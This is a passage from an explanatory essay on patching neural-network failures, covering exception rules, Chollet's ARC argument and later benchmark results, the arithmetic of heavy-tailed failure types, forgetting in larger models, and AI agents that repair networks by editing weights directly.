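The containment column does not imply that exception rules generalise badly. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that IBM researchers compared them with learned models for cleaning up Indian street addresses. The methods did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the training data, but the rules did much better on addresses from all over India. The suggested explanation is that the rule writers knew what an address should look like. That advantage depends on having someone who can put the knowledge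 into words.

Single-answer exception rules largely avoid the build-up of false acceptances that comes with adding gates. Exactly one rule decides each case, so a new exception for thyroid patients with high TSH can't apply to patients whose TSH is normal. An exception with poorly chosen conditions still does the same harm as a bad gate, but only to cases its parent rule used to decide.

A team could put exception rules on top of a neural network's outputs. For the driver-assistance system, an exception might apply when one detector registers darkness and another registers a small moving object. The team could read this rule and delete it if it caused trouble. But both detectors would probably be neural networks, and retraining either one could change which images the exception covers, even if nobody edited the rule. The team would have to rerun the stored cases after each retraining, as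 it would after changing the rule.

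## Do larger models and AI debuggers end the pattern?

Gates, exception rules and constrained retraining all deal with known failures. Larger models could reduce the need for such fixes by making fewer mistakes. AI agents could make the fixes easy if they can find a fault inside a network and remove it without breaking anything else.

### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in August 2024 that language models had made no real progress on their known weak points. He was speaking at the AGI-24 conference in Seattle, and Metacast has a transcript of the talk. The argument runs roughly as follows:

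1. Language models match a question to familiar ones without taking in what it says. Early versions of ChatGPT said that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the well-known riddle compares equal weights.
2. This weakness comes from the method itself, which fits a curve to a dataset, and more than five years of work had not reduced it.
3. People correct the failures that become known. Developers keep fine-tuning their models on data that contractors produce in response to past questions. Chollet put the number of people doing such work full time at 10,000 to 30,000.
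4. Each correction covers one question. If a user rephrases it or changes the names, the model starts failing again. Chollet, too, called this whack-a-mole.
5. A model's performance therefore depends on how familiar a task is and not on how complex it is. Even very simple problems are out of reach if they are unfamiliar.

He concluded that good exam results show stored skill, and that developers could keep patching forever without producing a system that can handle new situations.

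The examples support the first step well. The third and fourth steps have weaker support, because Chollet gave no source for the number of contractors and did not measure how far a typical correction carries over to other questions.

Chollet did offer a way to test the argument, using his ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a coloured grid and a changed version of it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and every puzzle has a different rule. At the time, most leading language models solved 5% to 9% of the puzzles and the best solved 21%, while two people solved 97% to 98%. Chollet said the 21% might come from memorised patterns or from a small amount of real reasoning, which developers could build on to make the models more general.

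### What the results of 2025 and 2026 change

Language models now solve these puzzles and much harder ones. In the annual contest, the winning score on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid and a list of permitted actions and has to work out the goal. Two months before the games came out in March 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report Chollet co-wrote, concluded that AI reasoning was still limited by what the models knew. The first results seemed to support this, with every leading model scoring below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. But by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when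 the system also preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Developers may well have trained their models on similar games, so these scores don't show that practice is unnecessary. But some of the gains came without any change to the weights. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by turning on two settings, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and one that compresses long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports a larger gain from Schema, a program that makes the model write each game's rules as code, check the code against what happens and use it to plan moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored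 95.35% with Schema, compared with 13.33% in an ordinary test. The comparison slightly favors Schema, because it replayed the games that went badly, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Still, both runs used the same model, so corrections to individual answers can't explain the 82-point gain.

These results refute the second and fifth steps of the argument. The weakness was not permanent, and language models can now solve simple but unfamiliar problems. The fourth step still stands, because none of these tests measured whether correcting one answer also corrects its variants. Claude Haiku 4.5, released more than a year after the talk, still judged the same sum right or wrong depending on how the question was worded.

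Chollet sees the results as support for his view that intelligence requires adapting to each problem. In The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, he argues that the newer systems succeed because they do this while they run. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his claim that simply making models bigger has run its course. He has a point about the method, since the systems that do best on ARC work out a new solution for each puzzle. But these systems are still built on language models, which he said in 2024 were the problem.

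Adapting while running also avoids interference. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. They record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files and reread them later, so learning one game can't damage the weights that another game relies on. If a team wanted to keep such notes as a permanent fix, the system would need a scope gate to decide which notes apply to a new input.

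### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a much better model has some failures left, and a team may want to fix those one at a time. How much this helps depends on how common the rare failures are in total.

Suppose a network has a million types of failure, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common type occurs a tenth as often as the most common. The share of failures that a team removes by fixing the n commonest types is then

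(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

The bottom line adds up to about 14.39. If the frequencies fall as 1/rank² instead, the tenth type occurs a hundredth as often as the first, and the result is completely different:

| Types fixed | Failures removed, 1/rank | Failures removed, 1/rank² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 99.94% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 99.994% |
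| 100,000 | 84% | 99.9995% |

With 1/rank, each tenfold increase in work removes only another 16% of the original failures.

The table assumes that fixes never break anything. Suppose the network fails on 10,000 of a million inputs, and each fix breaks one input that used to work. With 1/rank, the failure type at rank r causes about 695 ÷ r failures, so fixes beyond about rank 695 break more than they repair. A team that stops there has about 5,050 old failures and 695 new ones, or roughly 5,750 in total. With 1/rank², the break-even point is at about rank 78, and only about 155 failures remain in total. With the same damage per fix, the team reduces failures by 43% in the first case and 98% in the second.

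Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars, also warned in 2018 that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make the cars safe enough if surprises on the road have a heavy tail, meaning that rare ones together make up a large share. He was raising a possibility, not reporting a measurement. Public data can't settle the question because US crash reports count collisions, not a network's underlying mistakes, and companies keep their failure logs private.

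A company could check its own log with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next failure is of a type never seen before is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of failures logged. In a log of 10,000 failures, the 1/rank pattern would produce about 4,650 types seen once, so the chance that the next failure is new would be about 46.5%. The 1/rank² pattern would produce about 70, for a chance of about 0.7%. The estimate depends on how finely people divide the types. If they count cyclists at night in the rain separately from other cyclists at night, they will find more types that occur only once.

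Better general training can avoid the slow progress shown in the 1/rank column, because a single change may remove thousands of types of failure at once. The same change can also cause failures on more than one input that the network used to handle correctly.

### Do larger networks forget less?

The evidence on whether larger models better preserve old behaviour is mixed. Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer found in 2022 that large pretrained image classifiers forgot far less than networks trained from scratch, and that this resistance grew with network size and the amount of pretraining data. The networks' internal responses to different classes were also closer to perpendicular in larger networks, which should reduce interference.

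Yun Luo and colleagues found the opposite in 2023. Among language models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more during a series of fine-tuning tasks. They suggested that the larger models had more to lose because they started with higher scores. More pretraining can hurt too. Jacob Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse after fine-tuning than the same model pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

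You and colleagues found that methods designed for repair worked less well on more complex networks, but the largest network in their study also had the hardest dataset, so size may not be the reason. All of these networks are small by the standards of late 2026, so neither trend will necessarily continue in models a hundred times larger.

### Agents that edit weights

A general-purpose language model can also act as an agent that reads and changes another network's weights directly, without gradient descent. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues named this "weight-space programming" in November 2026. In the most striking repair described in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the agent changed 131,072 weights in a small language model, or 0.016% of the total, and the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model also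 became better at following instructions. The paper warns that an agent may find such an edit by trial and error without understanding the network. A team that only wants a working model may not mind, but it then has little basis for guessing what else the edit changed.

*Bench the Weights* tests agents on 42 networks with planted bugs. An agent gets 25 minutes and may run the network up to 50 times. It sees the network's score and a higher score from "another network" of the same design, but nobody tells it that the weights have been altered. Faro and colleagues count a problem as solved if the agent recovers at least 75% of the lost performance. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 73% of its trials. The best model released in September solved 29%, and no earlier model solved more than one problem.

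Thirteen of the 19 models tested found at least one bug in two thirds or more of their trials, but they then often undid a correct edit. In 85% of these cases, the edit had shown no gain.

The bugs were designed to have this effect, since fixing any one of them had to recover less than 20% of the loss. Faro and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier that is 98% accurate without bugs. One bug mirrors the patterns that six units respond to, and the other sends those units' outputs to the wrong places in the next layer. Fixing only the second bug leaves accuracy at 68%, and fixing only the first leaves it at 63%, hardly better than with both bugs in place. Fixing both restores it to 98%.

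### When a correct fix shows no gain

This is a problem for any procedure that keeps only changes that raise the score. It would try the wiring, undo it because the score barely improved, then do the same with the mirrored units. It could repeat this indefinitely, even though the two edits together are the right answer.

The rule still makes sense for deciding what to release, as when Pioneer Agent rolled back a version that scored worse. During the search, a team can relax it by letting the agent collect edits in a working copy and then testing the finished combination. But trying every combination soon becomes impractical. With 20 possible edits there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and these agents could run the network only 50 times.

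The agent therefore needs some other reason to keep an edit that hasn't helped yet. In one problem, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both found the first of two bugs in a text classifier. Astra kept its fix because the repaired layers looked like the healthy ones, and it later solved the problem. Fable dropped the fix because the score hadn't changed. Across all problems, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept about half of their edits that showed no gain, while most other models kept a quarter to a third.

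Giving Gemini 4 Neon two hours and more runs raised its average recovery on nine of the problems from 25% to 83%. High scores on visible examples can be misleading, though. Three of the weaker models often reached 75% recovery on the examples they could see, but almost never on the hidden test.

It is unclear how often real faults hide each other like this, because the agent that planted the bugs had to redesign any that didn't. Learned shortcuts can hide each other, at least in theory. In Alavi's simple model of a car classifier, removing one shortcut breaks some cases, and removing a second corrects them. A team that rejected every change that caused a regression would reject the first removal and never reach the second.

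### Undoing damage and correcting a learned mistake

Agents work best when a fault can be exactly reversed. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image models with faults that can occur when a team moves a model to a new system, such as colour channels in the wrong order. The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 healthy ones alone. None of its edits lowered a model's score by more than 0.03 points, whereas fine-tuning often made models worse.

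Once the researchers knew what kinds of fault to expect, an ordinary script repaired 30 of 48 models, almost as many as the agent's 33. But on five kinds of fault the script didn't cover, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script only four. The agent had trouble when a second fault was hidden behind the first, as in *Bench the Weights*.

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) comes closest to testing the repair of a learned mistake. It covers ten kinds of work on small networks, and GPT-6 Astra did worst at repair, passing 84 of 138 cases. The model passed all 59 cases in which the weights alone determined the answer, but only 25 of the 79 in which the result depended on photographs it couldn't see.

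In the hardest repair task, a classifier of dog and cat breeds had been trained further on wrongly labelled photographs, and the agent had to undo the effect without any photographs. With three groups of look-alike breeds, GPT-6 Astra passed 12 of 43 cases. In all 43, it chose the size of the correction by eye and never ran the repaired network, although the rules allowed 50 runs.

Newer models are much better. On 30 difficult cases from across the ten kinds of work, GPT-6 Astra passed 13 and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29. Of the eight models, only GPT-6.2 Astra solved any of the mislabelled-breed repairs in that set. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani picked cases on which the older model had done badly.

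Even in the breed task, the agent is trying to restore an earlier network that worked. Fixing a network that has always missed cyclists at night would require adding a new behaviour without changing the others. One of the editing tasks required this kind of change. The agent had to make a cat-or-dog classifier label pugs as cats by editing one layer, without changing any other prediction. The label is deliberately absurd, but a real patch has the same form. GPT-6 Astra failed all four cases.

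In work summarised by Li, Cai and colleagues, Ropinski and Kranz found a similar result when they had agents edit image classifiers on request, for example to stop a network from confusing two classes. After an edit, overall accuracy remained three to four percentage points below that of the unedited network, a net loss of 30 to 40 correct answers per 1,000 test images.

Language models are harder still. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested agents on networks with up to 7 billion weights and found that the agents could not yet patch the language models. It did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, so this result may already be out of date. The agents also couldn't tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Sometimes no setting of the weights gives the right answer in every case, as in the earlier example with three cases and two weights. An agent that doesn't recognise this will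 keep trading one failure for another when it should ask for a new feature or a different architecture.
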